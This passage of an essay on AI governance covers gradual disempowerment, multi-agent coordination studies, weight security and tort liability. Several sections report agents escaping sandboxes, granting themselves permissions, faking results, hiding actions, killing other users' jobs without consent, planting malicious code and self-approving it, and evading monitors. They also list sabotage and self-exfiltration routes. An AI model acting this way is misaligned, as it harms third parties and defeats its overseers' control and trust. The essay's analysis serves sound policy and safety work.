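An aligned system can do harm even if its principal is not malicious. Krueger warns that AI systems might end up aligned with companies, which fundamentally care about profit and not about people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives the fullest version of this argument and applies it to economies, states and cultures. It extends the word "alignment" to these systems, meaning the degree to which they satisfy what humans want.

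People keep an economy or a state aligned partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies cater to people because people have money, which they get mainly by doing work that companies need.

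Suppose AI systems can do most of that work more cheaply. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Wages fall as a share of the economy, and consumers' influence falls with them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of those profits on changing policy and public opinion. People might remain comfortable while losing their say in what the economy is for. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

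This can happen without any model disobeying anyone. Each purchasing agent gets its company the best price, and each hiring system picks the cheapest competent worker, which is increasingly another AI system. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the process could begin before AI systems replace anyone outright, when people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, if those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully.

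The evidence for all this is mostly reasoning about incentives and a few historical comparisons. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use by the token (the word fragments that models read and write), compares a state funded by AI to the "rentier states" that live on oil. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' narrower point about representation, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can pay them generously and still give them little say.

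Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, so that the trend might branch, reverse or suddenly stop. This criticism seems right when the slide is treated as a forecast. But it doesn't show that aligned models would be enough, since the resistance he describes would come from people and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that this resistance might fail because companies could use their economic power to weaken it.

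*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI needn't end in disempowerment. The loss of influence is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining it. This gives institutional rules a fairly definite purpose, to preserve those means. A legislature could require that people keep the power to reverse certain public decisions, or tax AI use while lawmakers still depend on voters. *Position* urges governments to pass such a tax early for that reason.

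Competition rules are harder to get right. Breaking up a dominant AI company would limit its political influence, but competition also pushes firms to drop human oversight. A requirement that binds every firm in a market, such as human approval for large investments, would at least stop careful firms from losing business to less careful ones. Better alignment wouldn't have this effect, because a system that served its company more faithfully would pursue the company's profit more effectively.

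### Agents that each serve their own user

Things can also go wrong when every principal is an ordinary person with a reasonable request. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents 77 simulated scenarios in which several users share something that can't fully satisfy them all. In one group, 4 to 16 researchers share a limited overnight token budget for running their jobs. In another, four programmers want their fixes merged before a software release, but the shared testing machines can't process every fix in time. The rest involve urgent patients and a fully booked clinic, or people who share a food order or a holiday booking.

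They compared a single coordinator that served everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. These are the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could send each other messages:

| Environment and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
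|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Without a way to send messages, the teams sharing a token budget managed only 7% and 2%. In the scenarios with shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

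The reasons varied. As the token-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a better result for the group sometimes meant a worse one for a user whose agent had never agreed to it. With the shared orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of completed runs, that agent hadn't received the message by the time it paid.

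This is not a clean test of perfectly aligned agents, because some of the gap comes from agents serving their users badly rather than too faithfully. An agent that never acts has failed its own user, and in more than half of the Claude teams' runs with shared orders, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about somebody. Still, Paliskara and colleagues closed much of the gap without retraining any model. When they reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its pending messages, the request was honoured in 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% when they reran the orders without the check. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator.

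No single fix worked in every case. Adding a lead agent helped with the token budget, but letting only a lead agent place the shared order made almost no difference. It makes sense to put rules for coordinating the agents in the shared platform, such as the booking system or the budget, because each agent works for a different user and none has authority over the others. Aligning each agent more closely with its own user doesn't settle conflicts between users, such as who gets the last appointment.

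Trouble can also arise without competing users. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to nine agents running on the same model, a project manager and eight programmers who shared a goal. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating at least 27 of them, at $4,000 each, would bring the average across all 100 patients to $1,080 before counting the other patients' care. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

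Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing only the single agent, or only one of the jobs, would have been a poor guide to the other results.

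Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer tended to stay within its own part of the program, which is often what a well-behaved agent should do. Teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix, the difference was 4 points. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news job, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap.

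Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. A regulator could similarly require companies to test a team of agents in the arrangement they will use, and to name who is responsible for the combined result. Certifying the model as aligned would not be enough, because both arrangements used the same model.

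### The dangerous valley

A developer has little reason to release a badly misaligned system, which might ruin the developer along with everyone else. A very well-aligned system is mostly safe to release, at least if the developer means well. Partly aligned systems fall between these, in what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley", where release is worth the risk for the developer but not for society. This is because the developer collects much of the benefit while other people bear most of the damage.

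Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and benefit society, including the developer, by $3 billion. A catastrophe would cost $100 billion, but the developer would go bankrupt after losing $5 billion. The developer gains on average from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, while society gains only if it is below 3%. If alignment work cuts the chance from 30% to 10%, the developer will release a system it would otherwise have withheld, at an expected net cost to society of $7 billion. If further work cut the chance to 2%, both would gain on average from release.

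Everyone in this example judges the risk correctly. Guest and colleagues treat misplaced trust, a "false sense of security", as a separate problem, though it makes the valley easier to enter. A developer who believes the risk is 10% when it is 25% will release a system they should have held back even out of self-interest.

Partial alignment can produce that kind of error, because training may fix how a system appears without fixing what it does. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it. Success with today's models can also make people complacent about later ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft releasing its Bing chatbot without using available techniques to make it less blatantly misaligned. The chatbot did little harm and alerted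 many people to the problem of misalignment, whereas the techniques might have hidden the problem and then failed on more capable systems.

Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator can block a release whose risks exceed what society will accept. Access controls would reduce the number of companies and thieves who could decide alone to release a model. Outside audits would help against misplaced trust, as would releasing models through an online service that the developer can change or withdraw. More alignment is the right long-run answer to the valley, and Guest and colleagues strongly support work on it. But no one can count on a developer to wait until that work is finished, and a modest improvement may prompt a release.

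### Governing what surrounds the model

Many of these remedies control who may use the model, what it can reach, or who has to approve its actions, rather than changing the model itself. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* makes a general case for such controls. An auditor can't learn from even a perfectly aligned model who used it, on what data and under whose policy, because those are facts about the deployment, not the weights.

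The article borrows its solution from a 1972 US Air Force study of computer security. The study described a "reference monitor", a component that decides whether to allow each action. It had to be tamperproof, check every access and be small enough for people to verify completely. A language model is poorly suited to this role because text it reads can change its behaviour, and nobody can inspect its billions of weights one by one. So a company would put a small separate program between the agent and everything it can affect. When the agent proposes to send a file, the program checks the company's policy and the permissions for that task, then carries out or refuses the action and records the decision. The check that made agents read their messages before paying was a simple version of this. Like Khlaaf's rule about not forcing other drivers to brake, it applied whatever the agent was trying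 to achieve.

Such a monitor checks an agent's actions but not its reasons for them, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a damaging message. The article therefore treats alignment as necessary too. The monitor also enforces whatever policy its owner writes. If Mali's security authorities had installed an excellent monitor, it would have approved every request for a dossier and kept complete records of which official made each one.

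## What protecting a model's weights does and does not prevent

Mali's government could keep its surveillance platform going because it had models it could run on its own machines. Weight security aims to keep the most capable models out of such hands. Legislators might combine it with a law that makes developers pay for damage, and hope that the two together would take care of misaligned systems as well. The argument that they wouldn't goes like this:

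1. Weight security limits who can run or copy a model.
2. A misaligned model can do damage while its lawful holder runs it.
3. Liability changes a developer's incentives and pays people afterwards, but it supplies no method of alignment.
4. Nobody can pay for or undo some kinds of harm.
5. So a misaligned system can be dangerous while everyone obeys both rules.

The conclusion is only that danger can remain. The premises don't imply that such rules do nothing about misalignment. A lock on a laboratory door won't prevent an accident at the bench, but it may keep an infected animal from getting out. Someone who accepts all five steps can still think that weight security reduces the danger from misaligned models, perhaps by a lot.

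The steps about liability depend on how companies respond to the prospect of paying damages, and on which harms money can repair. The first two steps depend instead on how developers guard their models and what happens when those developers use the models.

### How developers guard the weights

The American research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why thieves would want a model's weights more than anything else its developer owns. Training a leading model takes data, know-how and enormous computing power, at a reported cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip all of that. He needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a description of the model's structure, which he might be able to work out from the weights. He can then use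 the model without restrictions or monitoring.

RAND counted 38 ways to get access to a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting a software flaw that its maker hasn't discovered. Others involve bribing staff, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before it reaches the company, or staging an armed break-in. Many are cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A defence against one route often does nothing against another, so protecting the weights requires many different measures.

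RAND sorts these measures into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should usually stop. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force trying to make the highest level, SL5, available to American companies. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) says SL5 might involve "air-gapping", or physically disconnecting the machines from outside networks.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
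|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | More than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
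| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Possibly, air-gapping |

The levels are a rough guide. RAND's 32 interviewees mostly agreed about what ordinary criminals can do but disagreed much more about what intelligence agencies can do, since the agencies' best operations rarely become public.

Anthropic, for example, listed ten security controls in its Risk Report of February 2026. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Employees' devices run only software that the company has approved in advance, and only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold the weights. People with special privileges have to prove their identity again every hour. The network also limits how fast data can leave sensitive areas. The weights take up several terabytes, so this limit slows any attempt to copy them and gives security staff more time to notice.

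### How strong the protection is

Anthropic designed these controls to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten private groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The insider category covers anyone inside the company who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This is a large exclusion, because an outsider who takes over such an employee's account may get the same access.

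According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report six months later, Anthropic said that frontier developers, including itself, still could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. It expected the task to get harder because new data centres add places to attack and better models help attackers faster than defences improve. Someone who can no longer misuse a model through its normal service also has more reason to steal it.

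Other estimates are consistent with this. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in 2026, put their security at broadly SL3, though it noted that some of Anthropic's controls resemble what RAND asks for at SL4. These are informal judgements, and outsiders have little to check them against because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences. In August, for example, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of its ten controls and didn't reveal which six.

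Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last revised in October 2026, sets July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of the company's internal systems. The company has built prototypes of isolated environments to see how much they would slow its researchers, but it put less work into the physical security they would need. It says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

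Even excellent weight security would not prevent all unauthorized use or imitation of a model. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a digital key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, though they never accessed the weights. A rival can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which RAND includes among its 38 routes.

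The know-how behind a model is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a brief chat or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. Rivals may also catch up through their own work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download, was comparable at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match later jumps in ability, such as Mythos Preview's. If they do, protecting one model's weights will keep its abilities from criminals only for months.

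Weight security limits who can run or copy a model, though it works much better against a ransomware gang than against a determined intelligence agency. Its weaknesses are bad for the public, but the argument would hold even if nobody ever stole a model again. It depends on evidence that a model can do damage in the hands of the people who are supposed to have it.

### Damage in the lawful holder's hands

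METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger the public before it has any customers. Companies' safety policies at the time concentrated on testing a model before its release, much as manufacturers crash-test cars, which makes sense if the main danger is to customers. But someone might steal the model, or employees might misuse it for their own ends. The model might also pursue goals that nobody intended, and sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. All of this could happen while the company is using the model internally, and some of it even during training.

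These dangers need different defences. Weights can be stolen as long as they exist, even when the model is switched off, so METR wanted companies to secure them before building anything more powerful. It recommended better monitoring and other internal controls to guard against misuse by employees and misaligned agents. It also wanted tests for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, public disclosure of how companies make these decisions, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers. It compared these measures to the rules for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which apply long before anyone has a product to sell.

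In early 2025 the part about misaligned agents was mostly a warning. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents broke out of the environments that confined them, gave themselves permissions they weren't supposed to have, made up results and tried to hide what they had done.

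METR drew the incidents from public documents, companies' private disclosures and its own tests, so they didn't all happen inside AI companies. Their number can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or how many tasks agents completed without trouble. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models do things their lawful holders don't want, but much weaker evidence that catastrophe is imminent.

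A case inside Anthropic shows how such damage can happen without theft. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the extra agents, and people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake. That would make it a malfunction, but no monitoring record confirms it. Either way, requiring two people to approve access to the weights would not have prevented the deletion, because nobody was trying to access them.

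Some of the damage has affected third parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets online, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, the agent submitted a genuine bug fix containing hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. The same month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

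These tests differed from ordinary use because the testers had switched off safeguards against hacking, and AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The testers were entitled to run the tests and didn't intend the attacks, though a defender of weight security could fairly reply that harm is unsurprising when someone removes a model's safeguards. But developers sometimes have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and protecting the weights from theft doesn't make those tests any safer.

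### Models that never leave the company

How a company uses its models internally matters more when it doesn't release its strongest one. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model stronger than any it had released and said it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is reassuring for someone worried about misuse by customers, but whether it reassures someone worried about misalignment depends on what the company does with the model in the meantime.

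*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues that the decisive moment may come before release. If a company uses a misaligned model to automate its research, including the training of the next model, the first model's goals may shape its successor's. By the time the successor is ready for the public, it may be able to pass its safety tests by pretending to be safe, or to talk people out of stopping it. Delaying the release for more testing would then be too late to address the problem. It could also leave the public and outside researchers knowing less about what the newest models can do. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

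This argument relies on a forecast about much more capable systems, and the essay concedes that early release probably increases misuse in the short term. A reader can accept the essay's point about timing without accepting its recommendation. A security rule that keeps a model inside the company leaves it with access to the company's code, the training data and the model's own safety tests.

Anthropic's February report makes a similar point in a more practical way. It assesses eight routes by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe:

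- doing safety research badly on purpose
- sabotaging particular safety projects
- planting flaws in code that would help later misaligned models
- corrupting the data used to train those models
- copying itself out and operating on its own
- running unauthorised copies within the company
- sabotaging research at other major AI developers
- distorting decisions in major governments

Only one of these eight routes, the model copying itself out, requires the weights to leave the company. The report gave reasons for thinking that the overall risk was very low at the time. If those reasons stopped holding, the model could still use the other seven routes, however well the company protected its weights.

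For now, it seems largely true that a model's lawful holder, unlike a thief's victims, can turn the model off. METR found that agents in early 2026 couldn't have hidden a large group of unauthorised copies from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. But the company has to notice first. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. It also expected more robust unauthorised deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

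### Where security helps

Weight security and alignment overlap in at least three places.

Thieves can strip out a model's safety training. Stripped-down models are common enough that the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* included two among the 27 models it tested for terrorist misuse. Theft is mainly a misuse problem, but it also makes misalignment worse. If a model tends to break out of its environment, its developer can watch it, limit its access and retrain it when it misbehaves. A thief who copies the model gets the same tendency and probably takes none of these precautions. Guest and colleagues recommend strong security around weights partly for this reason.

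Limits on copying work the same way whether a spy or the model itself starts the transfer. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and its network can send out ten gigabytes a second, a complete copy could leave in a little over three minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at ten megabytes a second, the same copy takes more than two days. The cap is only useful if somebody notices the transfer within that time. It works better if whoever started the transfer can't remove it, which may be why RAND asks for a hardware limit at SL4, whereas Anthropic's limit is in the network.

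Thiergart recommends treating AI systems as a new kind of insider threat, like an employee who might be working for someone else. She thinks containment could stop a model from immediately copying itself out or taking over the data centre, which would buy time to find better solutions. She doesn't believe any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely.

The third overlap is monitoring. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". These records could reveal unauthorised copying of files by either an engineer or an AI agent. Requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes also restrains both, provided that person reads what the agent has written.

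Anthropic treats theft and misalignment as separate problems. For models that could help experts design new biological weapons, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers show that neither customers nor thieves could use them to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security close to SL4. For misaligned systems in sensitive positions, it recommends that developers argue that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The evidence might include restrictions on what the models can access, reviews of the code they write, monitoring, tests showing that they couldn't get away with sabotage, and tests showing no inclination to deceive people. A developer could therefore protect its models from theft as recommended and still have no evidence that they won't carry out sabotage. Both recommendations are for the whole industry,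 and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them alone.

### What the total risk looks like

Weight security can be very valuable and still leave a misaligned model dangerous. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that over some period there is a 5% chance that thieves steal a model and cause serious harm with it, and a 2% chance that the model causes serious harm through misalignment while its developer runs it. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one of these harms is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 7%. Preventing theft entirely would reduce that to 2%.

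Now suppose that better security cuts the chance of harm from theft to 0.5%. The total chance of harm falls by nearly two-thirds, to 1 − (0.995 × 0.98), or about 2.5%. The chance of harm from misalignment is still 2%, which used to be the smaller part of the risk and is now about four-fifths of what remains.

This also changes what the developer should do next. Cutting the risk of theft by another factor of ten, to 0.05%, would lower the total only to about 2.05%, while halving the risk from misalignment would lower it to about 1.5%. Someone who looked only at the earlier reduction in theft risk might keep spending on security when better monitoring or alignment research would prevent more harm.

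The calculation understates the benefit of security because it assumes that security has no effect on misalignment. Suppose that 15% of the misalignment risk came from models copying themselves to outside computers, and that limits on outgoing data prevented all of it. The chance of harm from misalignment would drop from 2% to 1.7%, and the total to about 2.2%. The calculation also treats every serious harm as equally bad. A theft that leads to a month of ransomware attacks and a misaligned system that corrupts the training of its successors would each count once, although people could recover from the ransomware.

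## What liability law can do about misaligned systems

A developer that pays for better monitoring or more alignment research bears the whole cost, but many of the people it protects are strangers who pay it nothing. Economists call the risk to those strangers a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to charge whoever creates it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for imposing that charge through tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them and includes both negligence and strict liability.

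Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage to outsiders, and $2 million of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing prevents $5 million of expected damage. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage gains $3 million by testing, while one that expects to pay nothing saves $2 million by skipping it. Liability gives the developer a reason to test even if nobody ends up suing, because the developer acts on what it expects to happen.

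A tax on AI risk, an alternative to liability, would be harder to set than the taxes some governments put on carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody can say how much danger one decision about training a model adds. Weil expects harm from AI to be easier to trace to a particular company than climate damage is, which would make lawsuits more practical.

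All this assumes that the developer knows of something that would reduce the risk. With misalignment it may not.

### Naming the missing precaution

In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove a lack of reasonable care, usually by naming something a careful developer would have done, even if not every company does it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that US courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common, so voluntary safety standards may already carry some legal weight.

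The harder case is a developer that took every known precaution and still produced a model with the wrong goal. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, compares this to an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established alignment techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about aligning one.

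In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that even a careful user wouldn't notice. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to identify a precaution it could have taken to prevent the harm, and there may not be one. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to cover such cases. The developer would have to pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the agent intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct.

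The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Weil underestimates negligence. Releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Similarly, a judge in Britain's House of Lords said in 1951 that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a company that argued nobody could have prevented its model's behaviour. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence when sued over a dangerously misaligned model. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him, the company said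 it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

This shows that a court can treat the release itself as negligent, but it's less clear how often one would. The case is easy when a drug is too harmful for anyone to take, but much harder when millions of people find a model useful and it has some unknown chance of a serious failure.

Ramakrishnan would make these claims easier to bring. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, he wants courts to let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone, much as a jury may infer it when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it was careful. He also wants courts to widen the duty of care, because negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial loss. A customer defrauded by a carelessly released AI sales agent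 might otherwise have no claim against anyone.

Causation is another obstacle. If a developer carelessly skipped a round of testing, the claimant still has to show that the testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps by revealing the problem in time. Weil thinks this will often be very difficult with opaque systems. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the requirement before, for example by presuming that people would have heeded a warning they never got.

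### Paying without fault

Strict liability makes most of this argument unnecessary, because the claimant doesn't have to name a missing precaution. American courts already apply it to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, where debris may hit someone however careful the crew is. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes the same treatment for advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) adds that victims can't prove a developer was careless when the facts about design and training are kept inside its labs.

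Weil's most important argument is that strict liability gives companies more reason than negligence does to research new safety methods. Under negligence, a company that has adopted the established precautions gains little by inventing another, whereas under strict liability any new method that reduces the harm it causes also reduces the damages it expects to pay. This matters a lot for alignment because the established methods aren't good enough.

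Courts might not apply strict liability to AI without new legislation. Under the test in the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for judges, an activity qualifies only if it is not in common use and poses a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil says that training frontier models clearly isn't in common use, because so few companies can afford the computing power. Ramakrishnan expects that to change as more developers build dangerous models. He also notes that courts have usually refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, because the danger comes from the buyer's improper use. That reasoning fits misuse well but misalignment poorly, because there may be no buyer to blame when a model breaks out of its environment without being instructed to.

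Another option is product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. But it generally requires a sale or commercial distribution, so it wouldn't cover harm from a model that never left the company or from stolen weights. Ramakrishnan considers it a major advantage of negligence that it can cover both.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Either kind of liability can make a developer pay for damage it can afford. Weil's boldest proposal deals with damage too large for the developer to pay for. When a misaligned system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe.

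He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human overseers and from the weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The company evidently didn't know how misaligned the system was, or it wouldn't have used the system. The company was lucky that the misalignment came to light over one clinical trial, before the system could do something far more ambitious.

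Suppose the jury decides that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would let each participant recover $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) on top of the $100,000. The punitive damages would be 200 times the participants' loss.

The multiple grows once we take into account that the smaller harm might never have happened. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and its developer is worth $1 trillion:

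- The expected catastrophic harm is $10 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $10 billion.
- The developer can lose at most everything it has, so it bears $1 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $1 billion.
- The other $9 billion falls on everybody else.

Suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance that the system causes a related harm of $100 million, which the developer can easily pay for. To make the developer bear the missing $9 billion, a court hearing the smaller case has to award ten times that amount, because the case has only a 1 in 10 chance of arising. The punitive damages come to $90 billion, or 900 times the $100 million loss.

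Weil's general formula gives the same answer. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he sets a victim's punitive damages at

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction measures how much precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, compared with the average for all compensable injuries. If N is $9 billion, CP is $100 million, CT is $10 million (a tenth of $100 million) and the last fraction is 1, then S is $90 billion. The clinical-trial example does not adjust for probability, so it is right only if the trial was certain to hurt people. If the chance was 1 in 10, the award would have to be $20 billion, or 2,000 times the loss.

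American courts are very unlikely to allow this. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness and that judges resist high multiples. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the loss or more would satisfy constitutional due process, and it rejected an award of 145 times the loss. At nine times the loss, the punitive damages in the $100 million case would be at most $900 million. That case has only a 1 in 10 chance of arising, so the developer would expect to pay $90 million, or 1% of the missing $9 billion.

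The court has sometimes counted potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, and several justices pointed to the millions that the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the person suing counts. Hardly any of the people whom a $1 trillion catastrophe would hurt took part in the clinical trial. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, as Weil wants, but the limit on whose harm counts is constitutional, so a legislature couldn't remove it.

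### Harm beyond what anyone can pay

Without such awards, a developer has little financial reason to care how far a disaster exceeds its assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company worth $5 billion, whose model might cause $200 billion in harm, can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below show what each choice would cost the company, if it is always liable, and society as a whole.

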